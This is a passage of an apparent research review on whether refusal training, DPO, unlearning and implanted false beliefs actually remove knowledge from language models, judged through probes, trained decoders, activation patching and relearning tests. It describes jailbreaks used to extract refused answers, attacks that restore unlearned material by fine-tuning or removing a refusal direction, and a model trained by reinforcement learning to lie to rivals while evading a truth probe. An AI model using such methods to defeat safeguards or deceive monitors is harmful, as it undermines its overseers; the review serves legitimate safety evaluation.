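The rest of the effect came from slight shifts in neurons throughout the network. After DPO, 52 to 58 percent of neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction and the others contributed more, so the drop in toxicity was the difference between two large, opposing sums. Changing only the neurons that contributed less reduced toxicity by more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and by nearly as much in the other two models. The selection method partly explains these large reductions, because it leaves out every neuron whose contribution DPO increased.

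This is consistent with the experiment with seven neurons, since making a few neurons ten times as sensitive can make a model toxic whether or not DPO worked by quieting them. It also means that a monitor on the toxic neurons would have detected about a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama or Gemma. Yang and colleagues suspect that suppression spread this thinly is easy to disturb from anywhere in the network. If so, toxic behavior should return sooner in models with more diffuse suppression, which would be worth testing.

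Their measurements also treat toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron often counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

### Refused answers

Shrivastava and Holtzman tried their probes on much more than national IQ figures. They used 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Each group had about a dozen numerical questions, on topics such as divorce rates, corruption and how often members of a profession lie at work.

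In the largest model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the probes' predictions for most questions about occupations correlated with the jailbroken answers at around 0.7, and a few correlated above 0.9. Correlations for countries were even higher on average. They were noticeably lower in the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. Correlations for political leaders and invented people were much weaker. Answers from the role-play jailbreak were also harder to predict than answers from the jailbreak with worked examples.

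Each of these figures is for the best layer, which somewhat overstates the probe's performance. On a test set of 45 countries, a useless probe would typically have a correlation within about 0.15 of zero at any one layer, but its best correlation across 40 independent layers would be about 0.3. Picking the best layer therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.8, but a correlation of 0.3 on a test set that small would be little evidence that the probe works.

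A bigger problem is that the models freely answered some of the questions. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma refused to give an average IQ for 80 percent of occupations, but it refused to estimate the share of women for only 10 percent, and it always gave a yearly income. Finding an answer in a model's hidden states is no evidence about suppression if the model answers the question when asked.

It is also unclear where the jailbroken answers come from. A model with no stored figure for the average IQ of accountants could still make up a plausible one from other things it associates with accountants, such as degrees and salaries. Those associations are probably in the hidden states whenever the word "accountants" appears, so a probe could learn to derive the same number from them. The probe would then predict the jailbroken answer very well even though the model had no stored answer.

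The probes did poorly on invented people, about whom the models have no stored facts and must make up every answer. This is rough evidence that stored information explains the results for countries and occupations. But the probes also did poorly on real political leaders, some of whom the models presumably know a lot about.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on hidden states from the jailbreak prompts, where a made-up answer should be easier to read. With the worked examples, correlations rose by more than 0.1 for nearly every question, which suggests the models were making up at least part of the answer. With the role-play, the change in correlation ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

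The researchers' best evidence that the jailbroken answers aren't made up comes from base models, which have had no refusal training and so answer these questions directly. They trained probes on the base models' hidden states and answers, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. For many questions, these probes predicted the tuned models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned models. Most of their failures were on questions where the probes trained on the tuned models had also done poorly, especially questions about political leaders and invented people.

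Fine-tuning therefore seems to have left much of this information in the same place and format. The jailbreak also can't have created the answers from nothing, because probes trained without any jailbreak could predict them. But both versions of a model could still be making up numbers from the same associations. Whether an answer is stored or made up on demand hardly matters for a prejudice, which can do as much harm either way. It matters more for a password or a home address, which no model can work out from associations.

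The last experiment tested whether the decoded values are related to the model's other judgments. Shrivastava and Holtzman gave the models up to 15,000 pairs for each question and asked, for example, which of two countries has more income inequality. From the answers they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

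In the largest model, the probe's predictions had Spearman correlations above 0.7 with these scores for two questions about occupations, one on IQ and one on the share of women.

The researchers conclude that the model actively uses the decoded information, but their evidence does not fully support this. The models typically refuse the comparisons as well, so the researchers had to jailbreak them with similar worked examples. Two jailbroken answers on the same subject should roughly agree even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. The share of women is also the question that this model rarely refused to begin with. Showing that the model uses the decoded information would require intervening on its hidden states.

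### Forgotten facts

Refusal training only has to stop the model from giving an answer, but unlearning is supposed to remove the answer from the model. If a probe really can still read the answer, that is a more serious failure for unlearning than for refusal training.

*Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 study of code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters, tested four methods of making a model unlearn deprecated functions, which are those a software library has retired. At every checkpoint, linear probes could tell deprecated usage from current usage as well as they could in the base model. A little fine-tuning also brought the deprecated code back, in two model families and for two libraries.

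The fine-tuning result is the more convincing of the two. A model that writes the new functions and avoids the old ones may need to tell them apart, so this probe could succeed even if the model could no longer write the old code. The probe also succeeded at every checkpoint, so its result can't show which models are more likely to relapse.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, went after the answers themselves. They first proved that a model can keep information in its hidden states while hiding it almost completely from its outputs. Suppose that some direction $v$ in the last hidden state has the same effect on every token's score. Moving the hidden state along $v$ then raises all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so information stored along $v$ never reaches the output. If the effects differ from a common value by at most $\varepsilon$,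 then

$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $S$ is the sensitive content, $Z$ is the next token, $C$ is the text so far and $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given $S$. The left side is the amount of information that the next token gives about the sensitive content. The hidden state $R$ contains at least

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

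where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$, and $N(\mu_S)$, the entropy power, is simply the variance of $\mu_S$ if $\mu_S$ follows a normal distribution.

For example, let $\mu_S$ be normally distributed with variance 3, and let $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The hidden state then contains at least one bit of information about the sensitive content, while the next token gives at most 0.04 bits. The theorem proves that this can happen, but not that unlearning methods cause it. Its guaranteed minimum for the hidden state is also zero if $S$ has only finitely many possible values, such as a list of names, because $N(\mu_S)$ is then zero.

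To find out whether real unlearned models are like this, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer to produce the answers to forget-set questions directly from that layer's hidden states. They trained it on 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. One question, based on a news article, was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, which treats forget-set answers as the rejected ones in preference tuning, the model answered 2004. The new matrix at layer 28, three layers before the end, produced the correct answer, 2005.

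Similar leaks appeared in fictitious biographies, news articles and hazardous biology. Three of the unlearning methods almost completely stopped the model from reproducing news articles word for word, but the decoders still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers.

The decoder may have learned some of this in its own training. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model used on the news articles, the new matrix has about 131 million entries. The biographies come from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and this forget set has 400 questions about 20 of them. Unless all the questions about an author are on the same side of the split, the decoder could learn details from one question and use them to answer another. The main comparisons, with the original model and with what the unlearned model writes, don't show how much the decoder learns from its own training. A comparison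 with a retain-only model would, because any success there would have to come from the decoder's training or from guessing.

With such controls, complex probes may give a better estimate than simple ones of all the information in the hidden states, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

How well RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs the model's intermediate computations, appears to remove hazardous knowledge depends on the probe. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model treated with RMU got 31.2 percent right, compared with 42.5 percent for NPO and 41.6 percent for a simplified version of NPO. Earlier linear probes, which also answered multiple-choice questions, found little hazardous knowledge at any layer. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders to write out the answers, they recovered substantially more from the RMU model than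 from the other two.

The decoder differs from the linear probes that missed the leak mainly in its task. RMU could defeat a multiple-choice probe just by scrambling the ranking of a few options, but this might not stop a decoder that has learned to write the answer in words. The paper attributes the miss to the probes' linearity, but its decoder is also essentially linear, since it multiplies each hidden state by a matrix.

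Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, came to the opposite conclusion about RMU. They didn't try to decode any answers. Their probes predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, and they measure how much of this information the original and unlearned models have in common. Let $Y$ be 1 for texts in the forget set and 0 for others, and let $B$ and $U$ be the hidden states of the original and unlearned models. The original model's information about $Y$ has two parts:

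$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}.$$

Unlearning removes the information about $Y$ (whether a text is in the forget set) that is present only in the original model. The information still in both models is called residual knowledge. To estimate it, a logistic regression is trained to predict $Y$ from the last hidden layer of each model, with a penalty when the two regressions disagree. The residual knowledge is the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the average uncertainty that remains after these predictions. If half the texts are in the forget set, the maximum is one bit.

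The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU are below. The forgetting score is the benchmark's standard output-based measure of how closely the model resembles one trained only on the retained data. The last column adds the two parts.

| Unlearning method | Forgetting score | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
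| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Simplified NPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retain-only model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The retain-only model is a control. If the probes could recognize forget-set questions from their wording alone, they should have succeeded on this model too, but its residual knowledge is almost zero.

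However, the numbers are inconsistent. The sum should be the same in every row because $I(Y;B)$ depends only on the original model, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The other two models in the study have similar discrepancies. Errors that large could easily explain the difference between simplified NPO and RMU, though the difference between gradient ascent and RMU is somewhat larger.

Even a perfect estimate would not show whether the forgotten answers remain. A model can represent that a question is about forgotten material without having the answer, or it could still have the answer after losing whatever marked the question as part of the forget set. This may be why the two studies disagree about RMU. The relearning results from Xiao and colleagues fit the decoder results better, because accuracy on hazardous questions after relearning was much higher with plain RMU than with another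 method.

### Trained falsehoods

Fine-tuning can also make a model give false answers to questions it could have answered correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. Fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

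Linear probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. A probe that has learned to track the truth should still be right on Bob's prompts, while one that has learned to predict the model's output should reproduce Bob's mistakes. Probes on the middle layers were usually right. The best method closed 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained on Bob's mistakes and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the lower reference probe and 0.87 for the upper one.

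Some probes did much worse. Probes on later layers sometimes repeated Bob's mistakes. On a set of science questions, even the best method closed less than half of the gap. Two methods that learn mostly without labels, by comparing statements with their negations, closed 54 percent of the gap on average. When trained on all the data instead of Alice's easy questions, they closed only 15 and 36 percent.

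These models had to keep the truth available because the same fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice, so the result is weaker evidence about training that suppresses an answer in every context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a closer case in *Believe It or Not*, where they tried to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model believe 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was a persuasive system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Another was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with ordinary web text. A third method, editing specific weights, mostly failed to produce coherent beliefs.

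The researchers then tried to bring the true answer back by telling the model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The study therefore has both a probe reading and a recovery test for the same kinds of edited model, which is unusual for a snapshot.

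The probe was a logistic regression trained on 200 general-knowledge questions to separate true statements from false ones. For most claims, both the prompt and the documents caused it to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Under pressure, though, models fine-tuned on documents usually stuck to the false claim, while prompted models often went back to the truth. The truth probe was of little use in predicting this difference, but anyone who knew which models had only been prompted could have predicted it.

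Slocum and colleagues also tried a more demanding probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 ordinary facts, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but with document fine-tuning it missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

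The implanted true facts are meant to stop the probe from succeeding just by recognizing synthetic training material, but they may not do so completely. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. So a probe may be able to pick out a false claim even if the model believes it.

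This probe missed the most plausible claims, and plausible claims also held up better under pressure than blatant falsehoods. The probe might therefore help predict recovery, but a person could make much the same prediction by reading the claims and judging their plausibility.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Apart from the pressure tests on implanted claims, most of these studies either take probe readings without testing whether the suppressed behavior returns, or bring the behavior back in every model they try. Neither design can show whether probes predict its return, because the outcomes are either missing or all the same.

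Goel and colleagues come closest to a forecast. They compared residual knowledge with the success of two attacks across model sizes, datasets and unlearning methods. One attack fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a refusal direction from its hidden states. Residual knowledge correlated with attack success at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. A standard output-based test of whether a model has trained on a text did worse in every case, at 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for removing the direction.

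That is the right kind of baseline, but it leaves out the unlearning method. In the table above, residual knowledge depends heavily on the method. If models treated with gradient ascent are also the easiest to attack, the method alone might predict an attack's success as well as the probe does. The regression also uses attack success to estimate residual knowledge, while a forecast would have to estimate attack success from residual knowledge.

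A forecast about individual facts needs a reading for each one, and Goel and colleagues have one of these too. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the probes on the original and unlearned models give to a question being in the forget set, its risk score is

$$\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|).$$

The score is high only when both probabilities are high. A question about one invented author had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 and a score of 0.82, while a question about another had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17 and a score of 0.12. Making the RMU model decline high-scoring questions raised its forgetting score from 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.77 when it declined the questions on which it was least certain what to write next. This shows that the score is useful for choosing which questions to decline. It would take a relearning experiment to find out whether the first author's details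 would return sooner than the second's.

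## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe and the model's next layer both take the same hidden state as input, but the probe's weights come from training on a researcher's labels, while the layer's weights come from pretraining and fine-tuning. If the later layers barely respond to changes along the probe's direction, the probe can be very accurate even though what it detects has almost no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason high accuracy doesn't show causal relevance.

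Intervening on the hidden state can change the output much more in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that hierarchical relations were linearly decodable in all four models it tested. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, intervening on the same directions often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

### Taking a truth probe apart

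A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to analyze a truth probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The researchers told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly and recorded its hidden state at layer 20, just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

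If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$, the probe's reading is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

The researchers ranked the features separately by alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in $f_i$ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had little in common. Their top 16 shared two features, and their top 200 shared 22, compared with about two expected by chance.

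They then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state, and let the model finish its answer:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's readings | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
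| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its reading about three times as far as the features high in both rankings did, but flipped half as many answers. So a researcher can't tell from the probe's weights alone which features drive the model's behavior.

An algorithm chose the features in the first row to reproduce the probe's readings, taking into account how active each feature was but without using any information about the model's answers. Removing these features still flipped almost as many answers as deleting the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1 percent. This probe therefore did pick up information that the model uses. Alignment was a poor guide because it ignores how often a feature is active.

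Even so, about 82 percent of answers stayed the same when the researchers deleted the whole direction. The model may have had other information to use, or its preference may have been too strong for the deletion to reverse.

The flips didn't make the model more honest either. In one test, the model first answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. These features seem to make the model more likely to say "True", whether or not the statement is true.

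The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for features high only in the probe's ranking. The main experiments cover one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

The researchers left ordinary logistic regression out of the main analysis because its most important features depended on the penalty for large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every setting. But when they listed the 30 most heavily weighted features under the strongest penalty and the 30 under no penalty, only 7 percent of all the features listed were on both lists. Probes with nearly the same accuracy can therefore rely on very different information.

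### Probes that track the wrong property

This matters most when some of that information is unrelated to the property of interest. Klein's restaurant-service probes also reacted to comments about food, and Klein found similar problems in other probes, including a set that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, gender matched the occupation's stereotype in 90 percent of cases. For equally accurate probes on a Qwen model, changing only the person's gender moved scores by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between surgeons and nurses.

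The probe's training data can create such a dependence even when the two features are normally unrelated. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person has no connection with liking the product. Klein selected training data in which negative reviews were usually in the first person and positive ones usually weren't. Adding or removing a first-person reference then shifted the scores of equally accurate sentiment probes on the same model by 11 to 22 percent of the gap between positive and negative reviews. With uncorrelated training data, the average shift mostly disappeared.

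Accuracy wasn't a reliable way to tell which probes had this problem. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the irrelevant property ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Testing probes on cases that break the usual pattern, such as female surgeons and male nurses, is a better check. Klein used this check to choose among probes, including some fitted after removing the gender direction. For the biographies, this reduced the average shift from 22 to 3 percent and lowered AUROC by only 0.002.

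These experiments edit the model's input text, so they show what a probe's score responds to but not whether the model uses the same information.

In a model that has learned to deceive, a truth probe can easily track the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

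Jayabahu trained a Gemma model by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same scores predict that answer with an AUROC of $1 - 0.006 = 0.994$. The low AUROC doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation predicted the true bit perfectly from the same hidden states.

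That second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled conversations with rivals. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may just be reading a copy of the input. Still, the result shows that a truth probe can fail completely while the truth remains decodable.

Refitting a probe can make it perform worse. Jayabahu gave a Llama model different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Under one instruction, a refit probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained under another instruction and then frozen had an AUROC of 0.986. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. A refit probe's failure is therefore weak evidence of erasure if the probe was trained only on situations in which the model behaves normally.

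A probe for a model's final answer can also detect what the model is about to write instead of what it will eventually decide. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined reasoning that mentions several possible answers. One intervention greatly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the intervention. An earlier attempt to steer the model with the probe failed a check on the experimental setup, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it. A failed intervention doesn't necessarily mean the model ignores the information the probe reads.

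### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests whether hidden states after unlearning still contain enough of the forgotten answer for a model to produce it. The test copies hidden states from one model into another. The resulting Unlearning Depth Score runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when the hidden states are no more useful than those of a model that never had the knowledge.

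The method uses the unlearned model, a retain-only model and the full model, which is the original before unlearning. The full model always receives the copied hidden states, because it can produce the answers and turn a usable hidden state into words.

Suppose the question is what genre an author writes in, and the answer is "historical fiction". All three models receive the question and the opening words of the correct answer, up to the genre. In the first stage, the researchers take the retain-only model's hidden states at the positions that predict the genre and copy them into the full model at one layer. They then measure how much less probable the full model finds the correct words. If the answer has $T$ tokens, the average drop at layer $\ell$ is

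$$\Delta^{(1)}_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t - s_{t,\ell}\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ in the full model and $s_{t,\ell}$ is its log-probability after the copying. A large drop means that the full model's hidden states at that layer normally contain something useful that the retain-only model's lack. The researchers ignore layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.

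The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's hidden states and gives a second drop, $\Delta^{(2)}_\ell$. The layer erasure ratio compares the two:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\Delta^{(2)}_\ell}{\Delta^{(1)}_\ell},$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If the unlearned model's hidden states hurt the prediction as much as the retain-only model's do, the ratio is 1. If they do no harm, it is 0. The score for the question is an average of these ratios, weighted by the drops from the first stage:

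$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(1)}_\ell\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(1)}_\ell}.$$

For example, suppose that only two layers count. The retain-only model's hidden states cause drops of 2.0 and 1.0, and the unlearned model's cause drops of 0.5 and 0.8. The erasure ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, so the score is

$$\frac{2.0 \times 0.25 + 1.0 \times 0.8}{2.0 + 1.0} = \frac{1.3}{3.0} \approx 0.43.$$

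An unweighted average of the ratios would be 0.53. The weighted score is lower because the layer with more of the knowledge lost a smaller share of it. A model's overall score is the average of its weighted scores across all questions.

As a check, the researchers scored models trained without 10 or 50 percent of the forget set. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 0.15 and 0.50, close to the fractions left out of training.

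Unlearning that badly damages the hidden states can cause a larger drop than the retain-only model does, and because the ratio is limited to 1, the score counts this as perfect erasure. The unlearned model might also store the answer in a format that its own later layers could learn to read but the full model's can't.

### How well the score detects knowledge

Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 metrics, including theirs, on the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They first tested whether each metric could distinguish 30 models that had trained on the forget set from 30 that hadn't. The depth score had an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for a metric based on the logit lens. The best output-based metric, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, reached 0.947, so looking inside the model worked slightly better with the depth score but worse with the logit lens.

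None of those 60 models had gone through unlearning, so this test doesn't cover the difficult case of knowledge that training has suppressed. The researchers tested whether the metrics stay stable on 150 models unlearned with eight methods. They rounded the models' weights to 4-bit precision and, separately, retrained the models on the forget set for one epoch. The depth score had a combined stability of 0.932, compared with 0.879 for the logit lens.

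They suggest that developers could use the score in place of some of these tests. But the stability test only checks that the score changes about as much after relearning as it does in the retain-only model, not whether models with low scores recover more of their forgotten answers. Each metric's test also covers only the models that the metric classifies as unlearned, so the set of models differs between metrics.

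The depth score's advantage over the logit lens is clearest in one example. After a model learned to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while the depth score was only 0.209. From layers 7 to 13, the logit lens showed complete erasure, but the full model could still make good use of the copied hidden states. The researchers think unlearning changed the format of the hidden states, which the full model's remaining layers could correct but the logit lens couldn't. At the last layer, where no later layers remain to correct the format, both methods gave the same erasure ratio, 0.254.

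The logit lens can also miss information that affects behavior in models that haven't undergone unlearning. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) added vectors to hidden states to make models perform particular tasks. In many cases the vectors worked even though the logit lens couldn't decode the task-relevant information. The tuned lens, which applies a correction for each layer, also failed to decode it in 93 percent of these cases. A failed reading therefore doesn't rule out the presence of information the model can use.

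In a second case study, a model trained to answer "I don't know" had a depth score of 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers. A simpler possibility is that the difference comes from where the method copies the hidden state. On yes-or-no questions, it copies the state right where the model would begin to say "I don't know". On other questions, the model has usually already been given the opening of the correct answer, such as "The author's full name is", so the score may be lower because the model is past the point where it learned to refuse.

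### Stored knowledge and how the model retrieves it

In earlier experiments, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which parts of a model change during unlearning (*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*). They used two fine-tuning methods to make 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OLMo models each unlearn ten well-known concepts, then restored parts of each original model.

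Each neuron in these models, like the toxic neurons in GPT-2, multiplies a fixed value vector by a coefficient that depends on the input and adds the result to the hidden state. Value vectors are commonly thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The researchers restored either the value vectors, the coefficients or the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. They usually did this for five neighboring layers at a time.

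To measure the effect, they compared the scores that each model gave to possible next tokens:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared difference from the original after restoration}}{\text{squared difference from the original before restoration}}.$$

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with recovery below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention outputs raised recovery above 0.3 from the middle layers onward and above 0.4 in deeper layers. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised recovery to 0.8 or more, and restoring both coefficients and attention outputs raised peak recovery above 0.9.

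Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieved the knowledge and left the stored knowledge in place. The better evidence for this is that restoring the original coefficients, while keeping the unlearned models' value vectors, reproduced most of the original output. Restoring the original value vectors recovered nothing, but that result is not enough by itself, because a restored vector has no effect if its coefficient is still near zero.

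The coefficients in that experiment came from the original model as it processed the same question, so they may already contain part of the answer. Restoring anything in the last few layers is also likely to have a large effect because so little computation remains. The results show that the late value vectors still work, but not that they contain the whole forgotten fact.

The side effects of unlearning fit the retrieval explanation. As unlearning changed the models' answers about the target concepts, it also changed their answers on unrelated topics. This would make sense if the models use the same mechanism to retrieve many facts.

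### Can the receiving model supply the answer?

Patching has a similar problem. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TULIP* that the model receiving the hidden state may already have learned the fact. Suppose a researcher scrambles the name in "The Space Needle is located in" and then copies in a hidden state from a run with the name intact. If the model now outputs "Seattle", the hidden state may have contained the answer, or it may have contained only enough information to identify the Space Needle, with later layers supplying the city.

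The same objection applies to the Unlearning Depth Score, because its receiving model has learned the whole forget set. The patch also leaves that model's hidden states for the rest of the question unchanged, so later layers can still get information from them.

The first stage partly corrects for this, because the full model also processes the retain-only model's hidden states. If it can produce the answer from them, there is no drop and the layer is left out of the score. But the unlearned model might still recognize the author, which the retain-only model never learned to do. The full model could then use that cue to supply the genre, and the score would treat the genre as still present.

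Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by using a receiving model that never learned the facts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all the TOFU authors and another on everything except a forget set covering 5 percent of the data. On its own, the second model correctly predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens in the forget set, presumably because many are common words or follow from the context. When it received a single hidden state from the first model at the last token, its accuracy rose to 100 percent. The information needed to predict the other 39 percent must have come from the copied hidden state.

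How early in the model copying starts to work is more informative than the perfect score. Copying the last layer's hidden state should almost always succeed, since the receiving model only has to turn it into word scores. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for the earliest layer at which copying succeeded and kept succeeding at every later layer. That layer varied widely between tokens, so a probe fixed at one layer may read some hidden states before the answer has formed.

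This control used hidden states from a model before unlearning. To audit an unlearned model in the same way, a researcher would copy its hidden states into the retain-only model. If the retain-only model then produced the forgotten answer, that would be strong evidence that the hidden states still contained it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because unlearning might have encoded the answer in a format that the retain-only model can't decode.

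Kim and colleagues used their finding to design an unlearning method that weakens each answer at the layer where it forms, which they estimate with the logit lens. On the same 5 percent forget set, its forgetting score was 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the next-best method. Rounding the weights to 4-bit precision lowered its score to 0.30. Kim and colleagues suspect the change is too localized to survive such coarse rounding. Evidently, a method can target the layer where an answer forms without permanently removing the answer.

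### What causal evidence adds to a forecast

A trained decoder can learn part of an answer from its own training data. If a retain-only model produces the answer from a copied hidden state, that rules out this explanation. It also shows that existing layers can use the information, so further training might only have to reconnect it, which is a good reason to expect quick relearning. Two findings from Song and colleagues support this idea. Their internal measure of access to forgotten names had a correlation of −0.72 with the Unlearning Depth Score, and the deeply unlearned models they tested recovered far less than the shallowly unlearned ones.

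However, evidence that a model doesn't currently use some information is only weak evidence that a suppressed behavior won't return. A suppressed answer has little effect on the output by definition, but further training could change this. Deleting a direction from an unlearned model might have no effect even if fine-tuning could later make the model depend on it. Patching is more relevant to relapse because it shows what functioning later layers could do with the hidden state.

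A probe can also predict relapse without reading a cause of it. It could make good forecasts just by detecting which unlearning method a model went through, but it would then probably fail on a new method. A causal measure might work better on new methods, though researchers would have to test it on methods they hadn't used to develop it.

Patching also gives little information about how further training will proceed, because it doesn't account for the learning rate, the choice of data or how improbable the suppressed answer has become, all of which can affect the speed of relearning. Predicting which facts will return may be harder still. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route that many facts share, so retraining on a few of them could restore it for the rest. Two facts with very different depth scores could then return together.

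## Forecasting relearning from signals measured beforehand

To forecast relearning, researchers score an unlearned model, retrain it, and measure how much of the forgotten material returns. Retraining the same model in different ways can bring back nearly everything or almost nothing, so a score can predict the result of only a particular kind of retraining.

### How much comes back

A good test ensures that anything that returns was already in the weights before retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn a set of them, retrained it on four-fifths of the set (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. The test answers can't be inferred from the retraining questions,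 but retraining may undo whatever was blocking all the answers.

The researchers gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The unlearning methods tested were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which increases the model's error on the forget set while training it normally on other text to preserve the rest of its knowledge. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent.

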